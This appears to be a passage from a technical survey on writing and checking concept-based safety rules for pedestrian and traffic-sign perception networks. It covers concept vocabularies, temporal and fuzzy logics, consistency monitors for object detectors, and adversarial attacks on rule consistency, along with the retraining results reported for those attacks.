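A network trained on human labels can still learn the wrong thing. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the bird labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". A network can then predict the attributes perfectly by recognising the species and outputting the attributes assigned to it. Alshami and colleagues tested for this by changing one attribute of a bird in synthetic pictures. The models detected the new attribute only 28 to 34 percent of the time, which is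 worse than chance, although most of them had a concept accuracy of 95 percent or more on ordinary photographs. If a verifier checked a rule about "black wings" in such a network, the rule would really be about crows and similar species.

### The concept that nobody listed

The loss in accuracy has also shrunk, at least for soft models. With an older image network, Tapli and colleagues' models reached 85.6 to 90.1 percent on the 100 classes of photographs, depending on which vision-language model supplied the concept scores. An unrestricted classifier reached 91.3 percent. With a stronger image network, their best model reached 96.1 percent and the unrestricted classifier 96.6 percent. Tapli and colleagues caution that these models still need testing for leakage, so some of the recovered accuracy may not come from the named concepts.

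A missing concept is harder to fix. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts. In a soft model, the score for the grade can also encode hints of this, and a doctor who corrects the grade unknowingly deletes them. A hard model's scores can't carry this extra information, so its recommendations can't take into account anything the concepts leave out.

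Engineers can add some unnamed neurons beside the concepts, but then the answer no longer depends only on concepts that a rule can mention. They can also let the network discover concepts, though *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) acknowledges that people must then inspect and name each one, which is impractical when there are many. Otherwise, engineers have to notice that a concept is missing, label it and retrain the network.

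For the car with three concepts, the missing concept could be a fallen tree. The first stage correctly outputs no stop sign, no pedestrian and no green light, which is the first row of the table. The score is 0, so the car won't brake, as we have already proved.

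## Where do the concepts and relations in the rules come from?

Someone has to recognize that "fallen tree" belongs on the list of concepts before a rule about fallen trees can be applied to a car. Engineers also need relations, such as the one between a head and the person it belongs to, which a list of concepts can't express.

### A small vocabulary for pedestrians

An engineer working on a pedestrian detector might start with these symbols:

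| Kind of symbol | Examples |
|---|---|
| Objects | Person, Pedestrian, WheelchairUser, Road |
| Parts | Head, Leg, Arm |
| Attributes | Seated, Moving |
| Spatial relations | on(x, y), overlaps(x, y) |
| Temporal relations | "always", "in the next frame" |
| Part links | partOf(x, y) |
| Kind links | "every WheelchairUser is a Pedestrian" |

Here are three rules in this vocabulary:

```
A.  for every h:  if Head(h), there is a p with Person(p) and partOf(h, p)
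B.  for every x:  if WheelchairUser(x), then Pedestrian(x)
C.  always, for every x:  if Pedestrian(x) and on(x, Road), the car brakes
```

Rules B and C together imply that the car brakes for a wheelchair user on the road, so nobody has to write that rule separately. Kind links save this work because whatever is true of every pedestrian is true of every wheelchair user. Part links don't pass properties down, since a car has a number plate but its wheels don't.

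### What experts can define

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, adapt ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, to learned components. They accept that nobody can define "pedestrian" completely, and ask engineers for the strongest partial definition they can write. Such a definition can use sufficient conditions, which identify things that definitely are pedestrians, and necessary conditions, which exclude things that definitely aren't.

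Their example of a sufficient condition is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and in a standing posture. In logic it becomes roughly

```
Ped1(I):  Object(I), and I contains l, l', t, a, a', h with
          Leg(l), Leg(l'), Torso(t), Arm(a), Arm(a'), Head(h),
          Connected(l, l', t, a, a'),  l ≠ l',  a ≠ a'
```

The translation dropped posture and left the head out of `Connected`, so a statue whose head lies on the ground beside it would count as a pedestrian. Both errors are easy to fix, but they show that even a short definition needs checking. A complete shop-window mannequin would still satisfy the corrected formula, so Salay and Czarnecki also suggest rules about context, such as that a pedestrian can't be in a shop window.

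The formula also defines "pedestrian" using "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head", which nobody can define in pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest a language closer to images, such as a jointed wire-frame model of the body, which a person can inspect and a program can fit to a photograph. But such models still learn partly from examples, so they have to learn body parts instead of whole pedestrians. That isn't clearly easier, since Schwalbe and colleagues' detectors for body parts were often weak.

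Their necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) had put the limit at 9 feet. The difference matters in rare cases. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, measured 8 feet 11 inches, and a parent with a child on their shoulders can look like one object more than 8 feet tall.

### Rules from physics, law and labels

Some rules come from physics and don't depend on what a pedestrian looks like. At 25 frames per second, even a sprinter running at 10 metres per second moves 0.4 metres between frames, so a rule that no pedestrian moves more than half a metre from one frame to the next should have almost no exceptions. But to apply this rule, the system has to estimate distances in metres and recognise the same person in both frames.

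Traffic law supplies duties, such as giving way at a crossing. It can also settle whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, though the answer can differ between jurisdictions. But legislators don't define what a person looks like, because they write for human readers who already know.

Annotated data supply a vocabulary that already comes with examples. Mangal and colleagues took their 522 comparisons from the attribute labels of RIVAL10, and *ROAD-R* (2022) does something similar for a driving dataset. Its requirements are sets of statements, at least one of which must be true:

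```
{not Brake, not Ped}       a pedestrian cannot brake
{not Wait2X, not Xing}     an agent cannot wait to cross and cross
{not Mobike, not Ped}      a motorbike cannot be a pedestrian
```

Rules like these take little computation to check because they mention only labels that the system outputs. Whether they are true depends on how annotators use those labels. A jogger who slows down at the kerb is braking in one sense of the word, so the first rule is true only if "Brake" is a label for vehicles. Since every statement in these three rules begins with "not", a detector that never reports anything satisfies all of them.

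### Mining "pedestrian" from books and tweets

In *A multi-level semantic web*, Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021) took their concepts and relations from what people write about pedestrians rather than from experts. From Google Books, online dictionaries and word-association tools, they gathered 1,207 terms that occur near "pedestrian" or have a related meaning. They kept the 303 closest in meaning, as measured by word embeddings, and used them to search Twitter. A language parser then split about 1.3 million tweets into triples of subject, verb and object. After filtering, they had an ontology (a formal network of concepts and relations) with 78 entities and 339 relations.

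Using this method, the researchers found that "wheelchair" was prominent in the ontology but absent from four of the five pedestrian and person datasets they examined. They added 608 photographs of wheelchair users to the training data of YOLOv5, an object detector, and tested it on 106 new ones. Recall rose from 87 to 94 percent, so the detector missed about half as many people. Precision rose from 15 to 76 percent, but that comparison is less reliable because the test labels use one box for the person and the chair together, which the original detector had never learned to do. A follow-up by Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) found that adding images according to such an ontology met accuracy requirements better than brute-force learning did.

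The ontology is much less useful as a source of rules. One of its triples is "bus hit wheelchair", which describes an event people tweet about and shouldn't be a rule for a detector. The topics the researchers found in the tweets include "Uber accident" and "criminal gangs on street". So the method is good for suggesting which objects to photograph, but someone still has to write the rules.

Connecting the words to images was also difficult. Barzamini and colleagues used a program to list the objects and relations in six image datasets, then compared the lists with their ontology. On average, only about 10 of the 78 entities and 3 of the 339 relations matched word for word. Matching by similar meaning found more, but it paired "drunk" with "bottle" and "accident" with "motorcycle". The researchers see such pairs as a way to link abstract concepts to things a detector can find. In a safety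 rule they would be dangerous, because anyone near a bottle would count as drunk.

### Human eyesight as the standard

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measure how much an image can change before people stop recognising the concept in it, without defining the concept itself. If a change doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the network's either.

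To compare frost with blur or noise, they need one scale for visible change. They use VIF, an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 for a perfect copy:

```
Δv(x, x') = 0               if people can't see the change, or it improves the image
          = 1 − VIF(x, x')  otherwise
```

About 2,000 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and answered "car" or "not car". The pictures included original photographs and versions altered in eight ways. For each kind of change, the researchers looked for the value of Δv at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. For frost on ImageNet photographs it was 0.84. The requirement for a network is then

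```
accuracy on frosted images with Δv ≤ 0.84   ≥   accuracy on the originals
```

A companion requirement is that the network keep its own earlier answer. Checking this doesn't require labels on the test images. This requirement's limit for frost is 0.91.

None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. Accuracy is a misleading measure of the shortfalls when few pictures show a car. With frost, ResNet50's accuracy fell only from 99.6 to 99.1 percent. On CIFAR-10, one network's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 91.3 percent when the contrast changed. One CIFAR-10 picture in ten shows a car, so if the test had the same mix, a program that never reported a car would score 90 percent.

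The researchers call the requirements "machine-verifiable", but their program checks them on random samples and doesn't prove them for every frosted image. The limits also apply only to one kind of picture. For the small, blurry images of CIFAR-10, the frost limit is 0.61 instead of 0.84, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own cameras. That would give it a defensible meaning for "light frost" in a rule.

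### A logic for objects that persist

Many rules about perception concern the same object at different times. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Different sensors had detected her, but the perception system didn't classify her consistently and so didn't predict her path (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022, *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*).

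Their language, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), can state the rule that was broken. For an object that already has a class, it says

```
□ ∀Id1@x. ( C(Id1) > 0  ⇒
      □ ∀Id3. ( (F − x ≥ 1  ∧  Id3 = Id1)  ⇒  C(Id3) = C(Id1) ) )
```

The formula means that once an object has a class, it keeps that class for as long as it appears. The box □ means "always". `∀Id1@x` goes through every object in the current frame and stores the frame's number as x. C gives an object's class, with 0 for "none yet". F is the number of the frame being checked, so F − x ≥ 1 means at least one frame later.

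Hekmatnejad and colleagues apply the rule to six frames from KITTI, a standard driving dataset, using classes from the detector SqueezeDet. SqueezeDet labels one object a cyclist in the first two frames and a pedestrian in the third, less than a tenth of a second after the start, which violates the rule. Detecting this violation doesn't require knowing which class was right. The same approach found mismatches in KITTI's human-made labels.

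STPL also has spatial terms. The intersection of two boxes is a region, and a formula can check whether that region is empty or how large it is. Engineers can then write rules such as "every detected car's box overlaps its own position in later frames".

The formula relies on a detector, a classifier and a tracker that gives each object one permanent number. For the six frames, the researchers assigned the numbers by hand. If no tracker is available, they can treat overlapping boxes of the same class in different frames as the same object, but the formulas get longer and the results more conservative. They also assume that the detector always detects objects, so a pedestrian it never detects can't violate the rule. A pedestrian it consistently labels as a car can't violate the rule either.

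STPL checks recordings and doesn't prove anything about future drives. Even checking a recording can take very long for arbitrary formulas, but the time grows only polynomially for a large fragment of the logic.

### Rules over scene graphs

A scene graph represents an image as a network whose nodes are objects and whose edges are relations, such as "pedestrian – crossing – road". One of the rules that Zheng and colleagues propose for autonomous vehicles is that pedestrians and vehicles never overlap in space. In symbols, with G for "always":

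```
G ∀p ∀v. ( Pedestrian(p) ∧ Vehicle(v)  →  ¬overlaps(p, v) )
```

This is shorter than the STPL formula because the graph already contains the relation. Whatever builds the graph must therefore compute the `overlaps` edge, and must do so in three dimensions, because in a flat image a pedestrian who walks past a parked van overlaps it for several seconds. Someone climbing into a taxi also breaks the rule unless the graph stops labelling them as a pedestrian at the door.

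Zheng and colleagues train a network to produce such graphs from video without needing a label for every edge. They turn a description of each video into a temporal-logic formula, measure how well the predicted graph fits it, and use the mismatch as the training loss. They report better results than existing methods on three video datasets. But a graph with the wrong edges can still fit the description, just as the XOR network got every answer right with both concepts swapped.

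Richer languages also need more detectors. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an engineer who wants to add "dropping" to a language that already has "holding" may have to build another perception module, with its own errors. This was one of their reasons for using reference pictures.

### Two million names for neurons

An engineer can also start with the network and look for names that fit its neurons. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) do this for a network that recognises types of scene. They choose the names from a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. Their method, concept induction, uses logical deduction to find a class that covers the images that activate a neuron but not the images that don't.

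The hierarchy's advantage over a free-text description is that it records which named concepts are kinds of others. It may already record that every wheelchair user is a person, so an engineer could use that link in a rule without having to write it.

Dalal and colleagues check whether a neuron named "sky" fires when an image shows sky and whether it stays inactive when the image shows only rivers and skyscrapers. Earlier work mostly tested whether the neuron fires when sky is present. Suppose it fires on 90 percent of images with sky and 40 percent of images without. If half of all images show sky, then sky is present in 69 percent of the images where the neuron fires. If only a tenth show sky, that figure falls to 20 percent. Dalal and colleagues therefore attach an error margin to each name, which estimates how likely the concept is to be present when the neuron fires.

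Concept induction reportedly names neurons with high recall and precision, and is competitive with CLIP-Dissect, which names neurons using CLIP, and with GPT-4. Human raters found GPT-4's names easier to understand than those from concept induction, and preferred names written by people to both. This suggests that two million classes are more than enough, and that choosing a sensible one is the harder part.

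### Does the network respect the links?

An "is a kind of" relation between two words doesn't guarantee that a network's detectors for those concepts are related. Schwalbe's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, develops ways to check this on object detectors of realistic size. It starts from Net2Vec, which uses a list of weights to read out each concept. One check tests whether concepts with similar meanings have similar weights. Others test whether the network represents the concepts its task needs, and whether its representation ignores details that shouldn't matter, such as a person's size.

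Suppose the weights are (1, 0.2) for "arm", (0.9, 0.4) for "leg" and (0, 1) for "wheel". The cosine similarity is 0.98 between arm and leg and 0.20 between arm and wheel, so arm is closer to leg, as it should be. If arm were closer to wheel than to leg, the engineer would have reason to distrust either the network or the readouts.

This is a good test for gross errors, but similarity can't represent most of the relations in a vocabulary. Cosine similarity is symmetric, whereas a head is part of a person but a person isn't part of a head.

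A kind link needs a different test, namely that every activation the readout for "wheelchair user" accepts is also one that the readout for "person" accepts. Suppose the two readouts are

```
wheelchair user:   h1 ≥ 1
person:            h1 − 0.5*h2 ≥ 0.5
```

The activation (1, 0) satisfies both detectors, but (1, 2) satisfies the one for "wheelchair user" and not the one for "person". Over all possible activations, one half-space fits inside another only if their boundaries are parallel, which is very unlikely for two separately trained readouts. So an obvious rule like "every wheelchair user is a person" will usually be false of the detectors, unless the engineer checks only activations that real images produce.

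### Who counts as a pedestrian?

Barzamini and colleagues ask whether a person is a pedestrian while riding a bike, carrying one or standing on one. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which excludes wheelchair users. It solves this by writing "person" in the specification instead, because that is what the engineers meant.

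Salay and Czarnecki suggest avoiding the question where possible. If the car only has to avoid obstacles, engineers can require it to distinguish objects from empty space. Salay and Czarnecki think ordinary software could do this to a complete specification. That requirement would protect the wheelchair user and deal with the fallen tree. But it won't help a car predict where someone is going, since cyclists and pedestrians move differently. A car that brakes hard for every plastic bag also creates new dangers.

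People also disagree about cases that look clear. Barzamini and colleagues chose not to ask participants whether their ontology was correct because they consider the definition of "pedestrian" too subjective. But they relied on a single researcher to judge how well the ontology matched the datasets, so disagreement can't be measured. Hu, Salay and colleagues showed each picture to five people, so their limits describe typical performance. Neither approach helps when two safety experts want different rules. Zheng and colleagues propose designing the rule languages with specialists, which may reveal such disagreements earlier, but someone still has to resolve them.

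### Rules with exceptions

Nearly all cars have wheels, but the rule "cars have wheels" often fails in photographs because a kerb or another car can hide them. An engineer can partly fix this by writing "visible wheels belong to a vehicle" instead, but that rule fails at a tyre shop, where wheels are displayed on their own. Schwalbe's example, "eyes usually belong to an obstacle", allows for such exceptions with the word "usually".

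A verifier has no symbol for "usually", so researchers replace it with something they can compute. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest requiring the right class in at least four frames out of five. Salay and Czarnecki suggest checking whether pedestrian heights across a dataset follow the expected distribution, which can reveal a bad dataset but can't show that a particular detection is wrong. Schwalbe uses fuzzy truth values, so that a rule can be partly true. All three approaches allow exceptions without taking into account which people are the exceptions.

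This matters because the exceptions are often people whom the designers didn't have in mind. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a simulated emergency-braking system. Its pedestrians come from a simulator's object catalogue, which offers men and women in casual or business clothes, boys in jeans and a sweatshirt, and male road workers. The catalogue has no girls, no women in road-working clothes and no wheelchair users. The paper includes the list, so readers can object to it. Barzamini and colleagues searched books in American English, so their results are less likely to include habits of dress or transport that the books' writers seldom mentioned.

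Extra data can fill such gaps once someone has noticed them, as in the wheelchair experiment. The form of a rule also matters. Salay and Czarnecki note that their description of a pedestrian doesn't fit someone who is missing an arm or using a wheelchair. As a sufficient condition, the description doesn't exclude these people, because "if it has two arms and two legs, it is a pedestrian" leaves everyone else undecided. If an engineer reverses the rule to "if it is a pedestrian, it has two arms and two legs", a network that provably satisfies it will never classify a person with one arm as a pedestrian.

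## How are rules about concepts checked on a trained network?

The rule "heads and limbs belong to a person" is useful even though it doesn't define a person. If a network's hidden layers represent an arm but its output includes no person there, the two are inconsistent under the rule, and a program can detect this without being given the right answer. Schwalbe and colleagues built such a check for two existing object detectors.

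Without a check like this, missed people are hard to notice. *TRIM* (2026) points out that a missed object may leave no candidate detection at all, so there is no low confidence score to reveal the error. By contrast, a detector that mistakes a dog for a person still outputs a box with a confidence score.

The two detectors were Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. Schwalbe and colleagues left both networks unchanged and fitted linear readouts for five body parts: eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. They applied each readout at every position of a hidden layer to produce a map of scores between 0 and 1. They took the scores for "person" from the detector's ordinary output, giving every pixel inside a predicted box that box's confidence score.

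### Truth values between 0 and 1

Suppose a pixel has a score of 0.9 for "arm" and 0.2 for "person". A program could cut both scores at 0.5, which makes "arm" true, "person" false and the rule false. But it would then treat a score of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. Fuzzy logic keeps the scores and treats them as degrees of truth. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, and the three standard fuzzy logics define the other connectives as follows:

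| Logic | a and b | a or b | a implies b | "Arm and person" | "Arm implies person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | a·b | a + b − a·b | 1 − a + a·b | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last two columns use the scores of 0.9 and 0.2. In product logic, for example, the rule's truth value is 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. All three logics agree with ordinary logic when every score is 0 or 1, and all give the rule a low truth value at this pixel.

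Gödel, product and Łukasiewicz logic can differ much more on "or", which the rule needs because a body part is an eye, arm, wrist, leg or ankle. If all five scores are 0.2, the truth of "body part" is 0.2 in Gödel logic, 0.67 in product logic and 1 (completely true) in Łukasiewicz logic, which adds the scores.

In the table, "a implies b" means "(not a) or b". Logicians also use a second definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, under which the result is 1 whenever a ≤ b, and otherwise b in Gödel logic and b/a in product logic. The choice makes little difference for the arm and the person, but it matters for a background pixel with scores of 0.02 for "arm" and 0.01 for "person". The first definition gives 0.98 in both logics, while the second gives 0.01 in Gödel logic and 0.5 in product logic. Photographs contain huge numbers of such pixels. Schwalbe and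 colleagues used the first definition because they found that the second caused many false alarms, even after they set the faintest body-part scores to zero.

### From one pixel to an alarm

The full rule allows for some distance between the body part and the person:

```
BodyPart(p)  →  there is a pixel q with  Person(q) and CloseBy(p, q)
```

This helps because a hidden layer has a much lower resolution than the photograph, so when the program enlarges the map for "arm", the area marked as arm can extend past the edge of the person's box and seem to break the rule. One version of `CloseBy` is the bell curve exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance in pixels. If σ is 6, the value is 1 at the pixel itself, 0.80 four pixels away and 0.14 twelve pixels away.

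If the pixel with the arm is four pixels outside a box with a confidence of 0.95, the right-hand side of the rule is at least 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 in product logic, and the rule's truth rises from 0.28 to 0.78. This version did better in preliminary tests but needs a lot of memory, so Schwalbe and colleagues compared scores only at the same pixel in the main experiments.

Treating scores as degrees of truth also assumes that the readout is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 90 percent of the pixels with a score of 0.9 belong to an arm. Calibration depends heavily on the training loss. With Dice loss, a popular choice for such maps, the largest gap between score and frequency averaged 0.62 on Mask R-CNN, compared with 0.15 for cross-entropy loss. Schwalbe and colleagues used cross-entropy and then tried a further correction that treats the readout's weights as uncertain, but it made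 little difference.

The alarm at a pixel is one minus the truth of the rule, so it is 0.72 for the arm in product logic. To score a whole photograph, the program averages the alarms in every window of 33 by 33 pixels, about as tall as a head, and takes the highest average. This prevents a single noisy pixel from triggering an alarm, but it also weakens the alarm for a thin arm. If the arm fills a quarter of the window and the alarm is zero elsewhere, the average is only 0.18, which may be why the best threshold for an alarm was always far from 0.5.

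### How many mistakes the rule caught

The test used 2,693 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Overlap here is the number of pixels that the prediction and the label share, divided by the number that either of them covers:

| Measure | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, person | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Overlap, eye | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Overlap, leg | 0.26 | 0.25 |
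| Overlap, arm | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Overlap, ankle | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Overlap, wrist | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Consistency with the rule | 0.991–0.994 | 0.975–0.988 |
| AUC, pixels | 0.83 | 0.84–0.85 |
| AUC, whole images | 0.62–0.63 | 0.67–0.70 |

The readouts are weak. An overlap of 0.13 means that a predicted ankle and a labelled ankle of the same size share less than a quarter of their area. The low overlap is partly due to the labels, which Schwalbe and colleagues made from COCO's marked joints. An "ankle" is a disc around a point, and an "arm" is a thick line from shoulder to wrist, regardless of the arm's actual shape.

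The consistency score is the average truth of the rule over all pixels. Both scores are close to 1 mainly because most pixels show no body part, so the rule holds there trivially. The shortfall from 1 is more informative, and is about two to three times as large for EfficientDet. The better person detector scored higher in every version of the rule. But this ranking isn't a clean measure of how logical each network is, because EfficientDet's readouts were also worse and may have detected limbs where there were none.

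An image counts as faulty if missed people fill at least half of some window. The AUC for whole images is the probability that a faulty image triggers a stronger alarm than one that is not faulty. Guessing would give 0.5, so a value of 0.63 is only a little better than chance.

The best trade-offs for EfficientDet were a recall of at least 98 percent with a precision of at least 60 percent, or a precision of at least 95 percent with a recall of at least 10 percent. How useful the first is depends on the share of images that are faulty. Schwalbe and colleagues put this share at 27.7 percent, without distinguishing the two networks. That fits Mask R-CNN's results, but EfficientDet's suggest about 58 percent. The F10 score gives recall ten times the weight of precision, and all six versions of EfficientDet's monitor have a best F10 of 0.993, exactly what an alarm on every image would score if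 58 percent were faulty. Such an alarm would have a precision of 58 percent and a recall of 100 percent, so the first trade-off is hardly an improvement on it.

The same problem affects Mask R-CNN. Its monitor's best F1 score was 0.47, and an alarm on every image would get 0.43.

The second trade-off is more useful. The monitor may miss nine in ten faulty images, but at least 19 of every 20 alarms are right, so an engineer can use them to collect mistakes for study. In the photographs that broke the rule most clearly, the researchers found that EfficientDet misses people whose faces are only slightly hidden, and that Mask R-CNN draws boxes that are too small when something in front of a person divides the body into separate parts. Some alarms came from animals and puppets with human-like features. An engineer can respond by adding similar pictures to the training data.

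Fuzzy logic helped mostly when the alarm threshold was untuned. At a threshold of 0.5, EfficientDet's F1 score was 0.42 with ordinary logic and 0.59 with the best fuzzy version. When each used its best threshold, both scored about 0.75.

Schwalbe and colleagues also tried the reverse rule, that a person should have a body part, to catch boxes drawn where there was no person. The AUC was at least 0.89, but such boxes are so rare that most alarms were false, and the best F1 score was 0.25.

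These experiments are tests, although the paper's title includes the phrase "enabling verification". They measure how often two networks broke a rule on 2,693 photographs, but don't prove that the networks will follow it on other images. The monitor can keep checking new images while a car drives, with little extra computation, but it can only detect contradictions. If the network misses both the arm and the person, the rule still holds and the monitor reports no error.

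A monitor can also learn to predict failures without any rule. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) trained one on tens of thousands of photographs labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone. The monitor compares the detector's hidden layers with the output of DINO, a large general-purpose image model. On the same number of COCO test images, it reached an AUC of 0.93. The results aren't directly comparable, because the object detector was different and an image counted as unsafe if the detector missed even one person. Still, the gap is large enough that one rule about limbs looks like a poor substitute for training on known failures. The rule's advantage is that it shows which part of the picture caused the alarm and why.

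### Searching for a small change that breaks the rule

Schwalbe and colleagues wait for a photograph that breaks the rule. An engineer can also change photographs slightly until the rule fails. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) proposed this in a short position paper, *Attack logics, not outputs*. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) carried it out in a longer paper whose title begins the same way.

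An ordinary adversarial attack looks for the smallest change e to an image x that gives the image a wrong label. The new attack looks for the smallest change that breaks a rule about concepts:

```
rule:             red(x) ∧ octagonal(x)  ⇒  stopSign(x)
counterexample:   red(x + e) ∧ octagonal(x + e) ∧ ¬stopSign(x + e)
```

The concepts come from linear readouts and the label from the network's output. A rule consists of one or more implications, each with concepts joined by "and" on the left and labels joined by "or" on the right. Any concept or label can be negated. Every logical formula about concepts and labels can be put in this form, and the rule fails if any implication fails.

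Ordinary attacks are a special case. To see this, replace the concepts on the left with "true":

```
true ⇒ stopSign        broken when the label is no longer "stop sign"
true ⇒ ¬speedLimit     broken when the label becomes "speed limit"
```

The first is an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label, and the second is a targeted attack, which succeeds only with a particular one. Adding concepts to the left side of a rule can only shrink the set of changes that break it. To break "red and octagonal implies stop sign", a change must remove the label, as in the ordinary attack, and also leave both concepts in place.

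The attack can also find rule violations that don't change the label. For example, a change breaks the rule "if it isn't octagonal, it isn't a stop sign" if the network still outputs "stop sign" but the readout no longer detects an octagon. In an ordinary attack, this change would count as unsuccessful because the label stays the same.

### How the attack follows a slope

To find such changes, Dankworth and colleagues use fuzzy logic to turn the rule into a number and then lower that number. Here is an example with invented scores and the Gödel definitions from the table of logics:

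| Image | Red | Octagonal | Stop sign | Truth of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| After an ordinary attack | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| After an attack on the rule | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Both attacks make the network miss the stop sign. The ordinary attack suppresses "red", so the result is still logically consistent: the network detects nothing red and no stop sign. In the last row, the network still detects a red octagon but no stop sign. Dankworth and Schwalbe describe this as the difference between attacking concepts and attacking logic. They expect concepts to be the easier target because readouts are noisy.

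The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that repeatedly shifts every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the number. The choice of fuzzy logic determines which scores these shifts are meant to change. In the first row of the table, the truth of the rule is max(1 − 0.90, 0.98), so only the stop-sign score matters at first. In the last row it is max(1 − 0.80, 0.10), so the next step would shift the pixels to raise the score for "octagonal". *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) notes that Gödel's "and" sends a signal only to the smallest score, while the signal from the product "and" can vanish when a score approaches zero.

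The second definition of "implies" would work badly here because it gives exactly 1 in the first row and small changes don't affect it, so the search has no slope to follow. Even in training, where researchers try to make rules true, Gödel's version adjusts only the conclusion, not the condition, according to *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020). *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) notes that nobody has settled which logic is best for training networks on rules.

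PGD searches for a change within a fixed limit rather than for the smallest change. Dankworth and colleagues set the limit at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 77 of a pixel's 255 brightness steps, compared with two steps in the CIFAR-10 example from the verification competition. They chose the limit by testing it on handwritten digits and then used it for traffic signs, so many of the changes to the signs are probably easy to see.

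Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that a rule holds, but Dankworth and Schwalbe sketch a method that could. Each concept is a half-space in some hidden layer, so a program could start from the half-spaces that a counterexample would need and trace them back towards the input. If nothing remained, no counterexample would exist. They expect this to be efficient because the region stays a polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, but this isn't true in general. Suppose a concept requires h1 + h2 ≥ 0.5 after a ReLU. The values (1, −5) and (−5, 1) before the ReLU both satisfy this, but their midpoint, (−2, −2), doesn't. The program would have to split the region into pieces, and the number of pieces can double with every neuron, as in branch and bound.

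### Readouts that can tell an octagon from a circle

The readouts for traffic signs are better than those for body parts, at least for shapes and colours. Dankworth and colleagues trained them on 7,227 artificial signs that combine shapes, colours and symbols freely, including blue, diamond-shaped stop signs. On real roads, every octagonal sign says "STOP", so a readout trained on photographs could use the word to detect the shape. This doesn't work on the artificial signs, because the word also appears on other shapes.

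On test images of the same kind, F1 scores across five networks ranged from 0.988 to 1.0 for the "octagonal" readouts and from 0.967 to 1.0 for the "circle" readouts. Readouts trained on labelled pictures can therefore distinguish the two shapes, which similarity to a caption might confuse. Symbols were much harder to read. The F1 score for the word "STOP" was 0.90 for the best network, VGG-16, and only 0.20 for a vision transformer. Recognising the word matters because the actual rule for stop signs requires it, along with an octagon and the colour red.

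At least one of the eight traffic-sign rules is wrong. As listed, the rule is that a sign means "no entry" exactly when it is circular and white with a red border. Speed limit signs also fit this description, so a network that correctly labels a 30 km/h sign breaks the rule. Adversarial training keeps the original labels, so the networks probably didn't learn to mislabel signs because of this mistake, but the mistake does affect how well they seem to follow the rules.

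### What retraining achieved

Dankworth and colleagues retrained five networks on equal numbers of original and altered images. One version used ordinary PGD attacks and another used attacks on the rules. As a control, a third version used changes that made the networks follow the rules more closely. If the control did just as well, the benefit would come from training on altered images in general.

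They used MNIST digits, GTSRB traffic signs and a deliberately biased copy of GTSRB. In the biased copy, each class of sign has a small rectangle of its own colour at the left edge. A network can learn to read the rectangle instead of the sign, and then fails when the rectangle is missing. The F1 scores on original images were:

| Data | Network | Before retraining | Ordinary attacks | Rule attacks | Control |
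|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | LeNet-5 | 0.968 | 0.973 | 0.975 | 0.964 |
| GTSRB | M3 | 0.985 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-8 | 0.831 | 0.907 | 0.927 | 0.919 |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 0.917 | 0.932 | 0.939 | 0.930 |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 0.880 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Biased GTSRB | LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| Biased GTSRB | M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
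| Biased GTSRB | ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Biased GTSRB | Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| Biased GTSRB | VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

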